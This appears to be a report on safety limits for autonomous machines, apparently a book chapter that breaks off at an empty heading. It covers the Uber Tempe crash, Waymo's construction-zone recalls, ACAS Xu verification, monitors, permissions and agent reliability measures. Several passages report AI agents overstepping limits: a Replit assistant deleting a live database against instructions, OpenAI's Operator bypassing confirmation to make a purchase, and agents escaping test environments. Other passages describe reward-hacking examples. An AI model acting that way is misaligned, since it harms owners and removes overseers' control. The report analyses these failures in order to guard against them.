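At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, was driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 45 miles per hour. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any pedestrian crossing. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, and she died. The car was within its written limits, because the road was dry and lit, the speed was permitted and the street was on a mapped route.

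The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators used the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
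| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go by combining the object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's goal, for instance, was usually to continue along its lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions, so it treated a woman who had been walking steadily across the road as a new object with no past movement. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary.

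The software did not assign a goal to people on foot away from a crossing either. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their observed movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The investigators explain that she was crossing away from a crosswalk and that the design did not allow for people doing so.

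The car still had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before the impact. It was 74 metres from where it hit the woman, and it needed only about 42 metres to stop, even with the gentle build-up of braking that Uber allowed. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid the collision within those braking limits. It then held back its braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it began to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as it could just to make a collision less severe.

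The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing causes.

It is not obvious that this situation counts as unknown under ISO 21448. Every city driver knows that people cross roads wherever it suits them, and Uber's software had a partial method for predicting this. The investigators criticised Uber for failing to manage the risk from limitations it could anticipate. Perhaps nobody at Uber had worked out what would happen if the software kept changing its classification of a person as she crossed, but someone could have done so by reading the design, without another 50,000 trips.

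The design has to cover any situation that can arise without warning anywhere inside the operating limits. A company can keep its cars off highways, but it cannot control where people walk on a city street, so Uber could not have solved the problem by adding "no people outside crossings" to its limits. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its braking limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

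### Why learned systems fail in unfamiliar conditions

Training adjusts a learned system's internal numbers until the system gives the right outputs for a set of examples, but does little to determine its outputs for inputs unlike those examples. The system will still produce an output for such inputs, and may assign it high confidence.

Sometimes the system learns to detect a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in training. If everyone in the drone's training photographs wore an orange caving suit, it may have learned to detect orange, and it will then fly past a caver covered in mud. Trial flights won't reveal this if the team dresses its dummies in clean orange suits. The drone's excellent record in those trials would apply only to caves where people stay clean.

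More training examples help, and so do more varied ones. But the developers choose the examples, so a situation they never thought of is likely to be missing from both the training data and the tests.

### Detecting that the machine has left its limits

The simplest check compares a measurement with a written limit. Uber's software did this by continuously matching the car's position against the map, and a drone can do it with battery charge or the width of a passage. Such checks are reliable as long as the sensor works, but they cover only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

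For other conditions, engineers look for indirect signs. One is how far a new camera image lies from the training images, measured with the numbers the system computes from each image. Another is disagreement among several separately trained versions of the system, since versions that agree on familiar images may differ on strange ones. But the versions may all agree and still be wrong, for example if they all learned from the orange suits.

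A third sign is an output that makes no physical sense. No real object turns from a vehicle into a bicycle within two seconds, so in Tempe a check for changing classifications could have shown that the software had failed to identify what was ahead. Such a check might also go off when a car passes a tangle of parked bicycles, and developers would have to find out how often.

False alarms are a problem for any detector of rare events. Suppose one situation in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar situations and only 1% of the familiar ones. In 100,000 situations it will give 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms will be false. A car that stopped at every alarm would be a nuisance and sometimes a danger. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more unfamiliar situations. Uber's one-second delay was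 meant to deal with false alarms, but it used up most of the time that was left.

In the space debris project that Farrell and colleagues describe, separate monitoring software detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. This is encouraging for faults that people can list in advance, but it's weak evidence that such software would detect conditions nobody has imagined.

Evidence from public roads is less favourable. Waymo reported in July 2026 that its cars had driven past signs closing a freeway ramp without recognising them (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Recognition alone isn't enough either, because a car on a faster road might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down but not stop, according to Waymo's filing on the flooding problem (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Filings like these record failures but not the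 closures and floods that cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them.

### Slowing, stopping or handing over

Once a machine detects that it is outside its limits, it needs a safe way to finish or abandon the task. Slowing down is usually the least disruptive response. It gives the sensors more time and makes any collision less severe. It also suits doubtful cases, because a car can speed up again if the alarm was false.

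Stopping is safer on a quiet street than in the fast lane of a freeway, where the driver behind may not expect it. There, a car may have to continue to an exit or a wide shoulder before it stops, which means driving for a while in conditions it wasn't designed for. A drone that stops and hovers uses up the battery it needs to get out.

Farrell and colleagues also describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work. If a drone loses its signal there, it is meant to retrace its path and land safely. This route is sensible because the drone has already flown it once, though the project team still had to consider collisions with mine equipment and, at worst, an explosion. The rescue team could use the same rule in its cave, with enough battery in reserve for the return flight.

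Handing over to a person works only if the person is ready and has enough time, and neither was true in Tempe. Uber's cars had an orderly procedure for reaching the edge of the mapped area, which Uber could foresee. The car sounded an alert in advance, and if the operator did not take over, it sounded another and gradually slowed down. The cars had no comparable procedure for unfamiliar conditions inside the mapped area, such as an object ahead that the software could not identify.

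### Roadworks on Waymo's freeways

Knutsson (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The permitted area then included freeways in several cities. But a lane that is open on Monday may have cones across it and people working behind them on Tuesday, while the map and the rest of the road stay the same.

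On 11 April 2026 one Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more cars did the same. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had changed how its cars and staff dealt with closures. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In its July filing with NHTSA, Waymo explained that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards over avoiding roadworks, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Better sensors would not correct the first fault, which is an error in choosing a response.

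Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its new software recognised roadworks better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be driving through them. The company also got better advance information about planned closures and arranged more help from remote staff. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, probably on 9 November, although *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives the date as 5 November. The next day another car tried to get past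 highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's spokesperson, who called that operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered places where construction workers were present. He added that the latest incidents happened after earlier ones in May had led to restrictions and corrections. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

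A Waymo spokesperson told reporters that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". By the company's figures, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The incidents may well be rare per mile, but they are not independent. Of the 24 incidents that Waymo described or counted in its two freeway recalls, fifteen happened on three days, when several cars with similar software made the same kind of mistake. A work crew may therefore face several such incidents in one night.

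Roadworks had been a known unsafe situation for Waymo since April. By resuming freeway driving in June, Waymo in effect treated them as known safe, which the autumn incidents showed was premature. Calling a situation "known safe" is always a judgement based on a limited number of tests. That judgement is especially difficult for roadworks because crews lay out cones, signs and trucks differently at each site, so a car that has learned to handle last month's closures may still fail at the next one.

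In November Waymo issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It doesn't yet have a software fix for closed lanes, so for now it is keeping its driverless cars off freeways altogether. This excludes many safe journeys, but the cars can reliably obey the limit because freeways are marked on their map, and they can avoid them without having to recognise traffic cones. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Potter reports that before the DMV lifts its ban, it wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

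## Listing and limiting everything the machine can do

Waymo kept its cars off freeways, so it did not have to predict what they would do at a closed freeway lane. Designers can limit a machine's actions in the same way. If they remove an action, nobody has to predict when the machine will use it. How far this works depends on whether anyone can list what the machine can do.

### Closed and open action spaces

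An action space is closed if the designers can list every action in advance and the machine cannot add to the list. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, can give only five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. An action space is open if the machine can build new actions out of simpler ones. A software agent that writes and runs code has an open action space, because every program it writes is a new action.

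Many machines fall in between. The cave drone's rotors can turn at any speed up to a maximum, so a list of its possible movements would never end, but an engineer can still calculate how fast it can fly and how much it can lift. Users can also extend a list that used to be complete. Farrell and colleagues describe Care-O-bot, a robot butler in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Users can combine its basic actions, such as moving, speaking and showing lights, into new behaviours. Researchers checked the robot's decision-making with model checking, which explores every state a model of the system can reach. They also provided a way to check the behaviours that users entered.

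Ten choices at each step already allow ten billion sequences of ten steps. Over twenty steps there are

$$10^{20} = 100{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would take about 3,200 years. ACAS Xu's five instructions allow about 95 trillion sequences of twenty, which the same computer could check in a little over a day. For an agent that writes code, the numbers are far larger. There are about $10^{198}$ ways to type 100 characters on an ordinary keyboard, and although most of them aren't working programs, nobody could list the ones that are.

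Designers can often avoid checking sequences of actions. Suppose they define a set of safe states for the drone and prove that each of its ten actions, taken from any safe state, leads to a safe state. A drone that starts in a safe state will then stay safe however many actions it takes. The designers have only ten actions to check, but they must check each from every safe state. There are usually infinitely many safe states, so they can't test them one at a time.

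### One property of ACAS Xu

Engineers first wrote ACAS Xu's advice as a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which might be too large for certified aircraft electronics. They then tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks, learned systems built from layers of simple calculating units called nodes. The networks need less than three megabytes.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered this insufficient because a neural network accepts infinitely many inputs and may fail on one that lies between those tested. They set out to prove properties of the networks instead.

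There is one network for each combination of the previous instruction (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 nodes of the type that matters here. It takes five numbers as input and scores each of the five instructions. The instruction with the lowest score becomes the advice.

Property 3 of the ten in the paper is that the network will not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards this one. A proof needs exact numbers, so Katz and colleagues translated "directly ahead" and "towards" into ranges for the five inputs.

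| Input | Symbol | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | $\rho$ | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft, measured from this one's nose | $\theta$ | −0.06 to 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees to either side |
| Heading of the other aircraft relative to this one's | $\psi$ | At least 3.10 radians, or about 178 to 180 degrees |
| Speed of this aircraft | $v_{\text{own}}$ | At least 980 feet per second |
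| Speed of the other aircraft | $v_{\text{int}}$ | At least 960 feet per second |

Let $R$ be the set of all inputs within these ranges, and let $s_a(x)$ be the score that the network gives to instruction $a$ for input $x$. Property 3 is then

$$\forall x \in R: \quad \min_{a \neq \text{COC}} s_a(x) < s_{\text{COC}}(x)$$

where COC is "clear of conflict" and $\forall$ means "for every". For every input in the region, at least one of the four turns has a lower score than "clear of conflict", so the network advises a turn.

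### How the proof works

The method, also called Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, here an input in $R$ for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If the search shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

Each node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If we fix which nodes are "on" (passing on their total) and which are "off" (passing on zero), the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which an older procedure called the simplex method can solve. But 300 nodes have $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is too many to try.

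Katz and colleagues use a network of two nodes to show how to avoid most of this work. For an input $x$, the first node computes $\max(0, x)$, the second computes $\max(0, -x)$, and the network outputs their sum. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Their method, Reluplex, starts with every value at zero. It raises the network's output to 0.5, the minimum required, and then raises the first node's output to 0.5 to make the sum correct. The first node now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which doesn't fit its formula. Reluplex allows this temporarily, then repairs it by raising the node's input, and therefore $x$, to 0.5. The second node's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at zero. All the values are now consistent, so the answer is yes, with $x = 0.5$.

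Suppose we instead ask whether the output can reach 1.5. If the first node is on, the output equals $x$, which is at most 1. If it is off, $x$ must be 0, and the output is also 0. This shows, without testing any individual input, that no input between 0 and 1 can produce 1.5.

On the aircraft networks, Reluplex split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a node only after repairing that node five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the nodes this way, the limits on the other values often determined whether each remaining node was on or off.

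Katz and colleagues checked property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks. They left out the three networks used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for about a minute or more. The search took just under eight hours in total and found no counterexample. The proof therefore covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the table, including those nobody has simulated.

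Reluplex also found an input for which the network violated property 8. Under this property, when vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". The fault had also appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. Under property 7, a network should never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large, but the search ran out of time before determining whether this held.

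### What the proof leaves out

A proof about a region of inputs doesn't apply to inputs just outside it. Property 3, for example, covers relative headings from about 178 to 180 degrees. ACAS Xu records angles beyond 180 degrees as negative numbers, so an aircraft at 181 degrees has a heading of −179 and falls outside the region, even though it is flying almost exactly head-on. The networks may well handle it correctly, but showing that would require another proof.

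The property may also leave out the real hazard. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or faster, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes an aircraft's heading by three degrees per second, so even an aircraft that started turning at once would move only about seven metres sideways before the two met. The proof guarantees that the network advises a turn, but if the aircraft are already at the same height, the turn may come too late. Katz and colleagues left proving that the advice prevents collisions to future work.

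People can also write down the wrong property. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks checked. The researchers then learned that these failures were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample shows only that the network violates the property, and somebody who understands aircraft has to decide whether to change the network or the property.

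A more technical objection is that the proof is about exact numbers, but computers round them. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of one kind and restored the equations if the error was above one millionth. They acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them. For property 3, rounding is a danger mainly where "clear of conflict" nearly has the lowest score.

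The problem remains nine years later. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the same network can give slightly different outputs on different software, so a counterexample very near the boundary may be valid on one computer and not on another. The competition settles such cases by running every network in one fixed version of the software. An aircraft manufacturer could deal with the problem by proving the property with a safety margin larger than any plausible rounding error.

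The proving software can contain mistakes. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes problems with hidden counterexamples to catch software that "proves" false properties. The tool that placed second in 2026, Vibecheck, was written largely by an AI coding agent, Claude Code, over two months. Users don't have to trust such a tool's author completely, because they can check any counterexample it finds by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, unless the tool also produces a proof that separate software can verify.

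### How far such proofs reach

The ACAS Xu problems are now a standard exercise. Some originally took days to solve, and attempts at a few never finished, but the 2026 competition allows about two minutes for each. It also includes much larger networks, such as a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

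However, a network's size is a poor guide to how much anyone has proved about it. The properties for the photograph network concern small changes to the pixels of a given image, and some allow only a single pixel to change. They cover a much smaller region than "every aircraft directly ahead". Ladner and colleagues also give results for a smaller image network that classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, a leading tool proved that the answer would stay correct if every pixel's brightness changed by up to two levels out of 255. For almost 7%, it reached no conclusion within 1,000 seconds.

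Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are even harder to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two image transformers deliberately made shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Even with unlimited computing power, somebody would have to express a property such as "does not mislead the user" as a condition on the network's numbers, and nobody knows how to do that.

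A more practical approach is to prove properties of a small filter that screens what goes into a large model. The 2026 competition includes two small networks that classify sentences, one of which recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Researchers reworded each question in several ways, used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around these lists. The task is to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

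Some of the competition's problems come closer to the question that Katz and colleagues left open. They combine a small network with a model of how a machine moves, and require a proof that the machine can never leave a set of safe states. The machines are simple, with states described by only two to six numbers. The proof also depends on the model of movement, which for a drone might omit the gusts near a cave mouth.

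### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker of programs' behaviour. To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete a particular file. For any program, we could write a longer one that runs it in isolation, where it can't touch any files, and then deletes that file. The longer program deletes the file only if the original one finishes, so the checker could also tell whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

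Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. A program that adds two numbers and stops clearly deletes nothing. The ACAS Xu networks are also much simpler than programs in general. They contain no loops and perform the same fixed number of calculations for every input, so a search like Reluplex, done in exact arithmetic, always reaches an answer eventually, though it may take far too long. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. They couldn't settle Property 7 because the search ran out of time, which is a separate obstacle from Rice's theorem.

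Designers can make proofs easier by keeping the machine simple. Farrell and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since learned systems are often harder to verify but usually handle large problems better. Designers can also use a cautious checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the checker can reject some safe programs too. A programmer may accept this for brake-control software, but few people would want a coding agent that could run only the programs such a checker accepted.

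### Actions that nobody listed

Learned systems often find actions their designers never thought of, because training rewards results regardless of the method. Suppose engineers train the cave drone in a simulator and reward it for mapping as much passage as possible on one battery. It may learn to switch off its rotors at the top of a shaft, fall, and restart them near the bottom, since falling uses almost no power. The engineers' list of actions included "rotors off" and "rotors on" but not the fall, and the simulator may not have included cavers below, whom a falling drone could hit.

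In a simulated game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI researchers built in 2019, players could move, grab objects and lock them in place. After much practice, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. The researchers had not planned for this, but the game's physics let a player push itself along even while standing on a box.

A search for higher scores also tends to find mistakes in the simulator or the scoring. Suppose one strategy in a million exploits a mistake and scores better than every strategy that doesn't. A person testing a few hundred strategies will probably miss it, but a training process that tries many millions may well find and reinforce it.

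A list of forbidden actions gives little protection when the action space is open. An agent that may edit a file but not delete it can erase its contents, and the owner loses the same information without the agent breaking the rule. A list of permitted actions is safer because anything the designers forgot is forbidden. It also makes the agent less useful, since some of the forgotten actions would have been helpful.

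### Monitors with a simple backup

A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks each action just before the machine takes it, and blocks or replaces the action if it is unsafe. Its designers therefore don't need to foresee everything the machine might do. The monitor usually has a backup controller that can do very little but does it dependably, such as making a drone stop and hover.

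A monitor for the drone could work as follows. The learned controller proposes a movement, and the monitor allows it only if the drone could still stop before the nearest obstacle. The stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the highest speed the drone could reach before braking begins, $t$ is the longest delay before that happens, and $b$ is the braking rate. At 3 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 2.1 metres. If the laser measures less than that, the backup controller takes over and brakes. As long as the laser and the brakes work as assumed, the drone can't hit a stationary wall, whatever the learned controller proposes. Engineers can prove this without knowing anything about what the controller has learned.

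The proof holds only if the laser detects every obstacle and the obstacles stay still. But the laser may miss a thin rope, and a caver may walk towards the drone. The backup action may itself be dangerous, for example if the drone hovers under a loose ceiling until its battery runs out. If the monitor is too cautious and keeps stopping the drone in narrow passages, the rescuers may switch the monitor off.

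Some monitors check several conditions at once. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot should hand over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all right. A person can look at the leg and hold it firmly and still not be ready to take its weight. In a simulated warehouse from the same report, a monitor checks the distance between a person and a robot that hangs from an overhead frame. The researchers based the required distance on existing standards for robots that work beside people.

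### Limits on place and speed

A geographic limit works by comparing the machine's position with a stored boundary. Such limits are easy to explain and check, and governments discuss similar ones for weapons, alongside limits on targets and time of use. They fail when the machine has the wrong position or an old map, and even when they work, they don't protect people inside the boundary. Because a fast machine needs room to stop, the boundary has to be some distance inside the line it must never cross.

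A speed limit reduces the distance a machine needs to stop. Slowing the drone in the example above from 3 metres per second to 1.5 cuts its stopping distance from 2.1 metres to less than 0.7, and it hits anything in its way with a quarter of the energy. But too low a limit can also be dangerous, because a slow drone may run out of battery before it gets out of the cave.

Software agents have no physical position or speed, but an operator can limit them in similar ways, by restricting an agent to a short list of websites and a certain number of actions per minute. The list fails if a permitted website can pass requests on to sites that aren't on it. The limit on actions gives people time to notice a run of small mistakes, but it doesn't help when a single action does all the damage.

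### Permissions and approval

In 2025 an AI assistant from Replit, a company that provides tools for writing software, deleted a live database that a working service depended on, despite instructions not to (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*).

Telling an assistant not to do something makes the action less likely but still possible. Since the deletion succeeded, the assistant must have had access that allowed it. If its account could only read the live data, the database software would have blocked the command, and nobody would have needed to predict whether the assistant would follow its instructions. An agent that can only read can't do much useful work on a database, so it is often better to let it change a copy and have a person or a separate program apply the changes to the live data.

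Permissions fail when they are too broad. Permission to edit customer records, for example, may include permission to blank all of them. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An agent that can read private files and send emails can send a private file to a stranger, although neither permission alone allows this. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs, and somebody has to consider each one. People under time pressure often give an agent wide access because it keeps stopping to ask for more permissions.

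The operator can require a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as paying a bill or sending a message, but this safeguard can fail too. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase. An approval rule is weak if the agent decides when to ask, because the rule then depends on the behaviour it is meant to control. It is stronger if the bank refuses to pay until the customer confirms directly. Even then, somebody has to recognise which actions are irreversible. An agent might make a hundred small edits, each reversible on its own, that together leave a document nobody can reconstruct. People may also start approving requests without reading them if they receive too many.

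Designers can sometimes leave every decision to a person from the start. DAISY, a hospital robot that Farrell and colleagues describe, collects patients' symptoms and measurements and suggests diagnoses, tests and treatments to a clinician, who makes the final judgement. A wrong suggestion can still mislead a tired doctor, but the robot can't treat anyone by itself.

To measure how well such limits hold, Rabanser and colleagues propose a safety score for agents:

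$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of its tasks, always with low severity, scores 0.99. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks but does serious damage each time, for instance by deleting a database, gets the same score. Most owners would prefer the first agent. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good performance elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. For the same reason, a buyer should ask for the frequency and the severity separately. A language model judges whether a violation has occurred, so the score also depends on which violations that model detects.

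### Agents that left their test environments

Developers often test new agents in a closed environment, which limits what the agents can do. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left such environments during testing and reached the systems of outside organisations. A developer who relies on a test environment to contain an agent therefore needs evidence about the environment as well as the agent.

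The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and is now preparing formal investigations. These could open in December, though the decision may slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, adds that each company had answered two sets of questions by 25 November. In the second set, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

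The Commission has not found either company in breach of the EU's AI Act. If it does, it can fine a company up to 3% of its global annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, separately from any liability to the organisations affected. But the Act exempts research, testing and development, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the rules can apply once a model has left its test environment and affected the EU market, and one of the organisations the agents reached has customers in the EU. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could also treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, which the exemption might not cover.

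## Repeating the same task to measure variation

Permissions and monitors restrict what an agent can do, but its work may still vary within those limits from one day to the next. Suppose an airline wants an agent to handle refund requests, and the seller reports that the agent succeeded on 80% of its test tasks. The airline can't tell from that figure whether the agent would correctly handle tomorrow a request it handled correctly today. To find out, someone has to give the agent the same request several times.

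### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

Agent A always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. The airline can learn which tasks A fails and avoid giving it those. With B, every request has a one-in-five chance of failing, however often B has handled that request correctly before.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with outcome consistency:

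$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$ over repeated runs. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1, and agent B scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$.

B has an 80% chance of handling a request correctly on each attempt, so its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. A handles 80% of requests correctly all eight times. Researchers write "pass^8" for success in all eight attempts and "pass@8" for success in at least one. B's pass@8 is over 99.999%, so a seller who quotes only that number can make B look almost perfect. Pass@8 is relevant when somebody can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with a program that has tests, but an airline customer normally gets only one decision.

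Real agents fall between A and B. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how well agents operate sliders, menus and other parts of web pages, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between the runs. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests ten language models on particle physics software, 231 of 280 combinations of model and task had the same outcome in all five runs.

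Running each task only a few times makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, agent B would succeed every time on about a third of its tasks by luck alone, and its measured consistency would average 0.49 instead of 0.36.

### Why identical input gives different results

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the output the same every time.

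In practice, a language model often doesn't give the same output when it repeats a task, partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and if it adds another 0.4, it still gets 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. The chips that run language models do many additions in parallel, in an order that can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks higher.

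Average scores can vary only slightly between repeated runs. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a 1,540-question memory test on GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, in which the best and worst runs differed by 13 questions. Some of that difference may have come from the automatic grader, because its grading of borderline answers also varied.

An agent's behaviour can also vary because a web search returns different pages an hour later, a database fails to respond, or the provider changes the model without changing its name.

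Small early differences can also grow, as they did for the drone that drifted at the first fork. According to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of the divergence between runs of the same task began in the first two steps. The details that agents passed to their tools were 28% less consistent with ambiguous instructions than with structured ones. The choice of model had a smaller effect. An owner who wants steadier behaviour might therefore start by rewriting the instructions, which costs much less than switching to another model.

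### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The study by Rabanser and colleagues, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The models worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers, and it succeeds if the bookings database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Each task accounts for almost 4% of the result, so small differences between models on τ-bench are hard to interpret.

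Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They reformatted data, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". They injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of the agents' calls to tools and other software.

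From all this they calculated twelve measurements, each scaled so that 1 is best.

| Group | Measurement | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of $(2p_t - 1)^2$ |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
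| | Resources | $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the average spread of cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with faults, divided by the normal rate (at most 1) |
| | Data formats | The same, with changed formats |
| | Rewording | The same, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
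| | Discrimination | AUROC of the agent's stated confidence |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations |

The second and third rows measure trajectory consistency, which is how similar an agent's steps are from run to run. Suppose an agent searches, reads and writes in one run, and reads, searches and writes in the next. Each type of action occurs equally often in both runs, so the agent scores 1 on the second row. Two of the three steps must change to turn one sequence into the other, so it scores only 0.33 on the third.

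### What improved and what didn't

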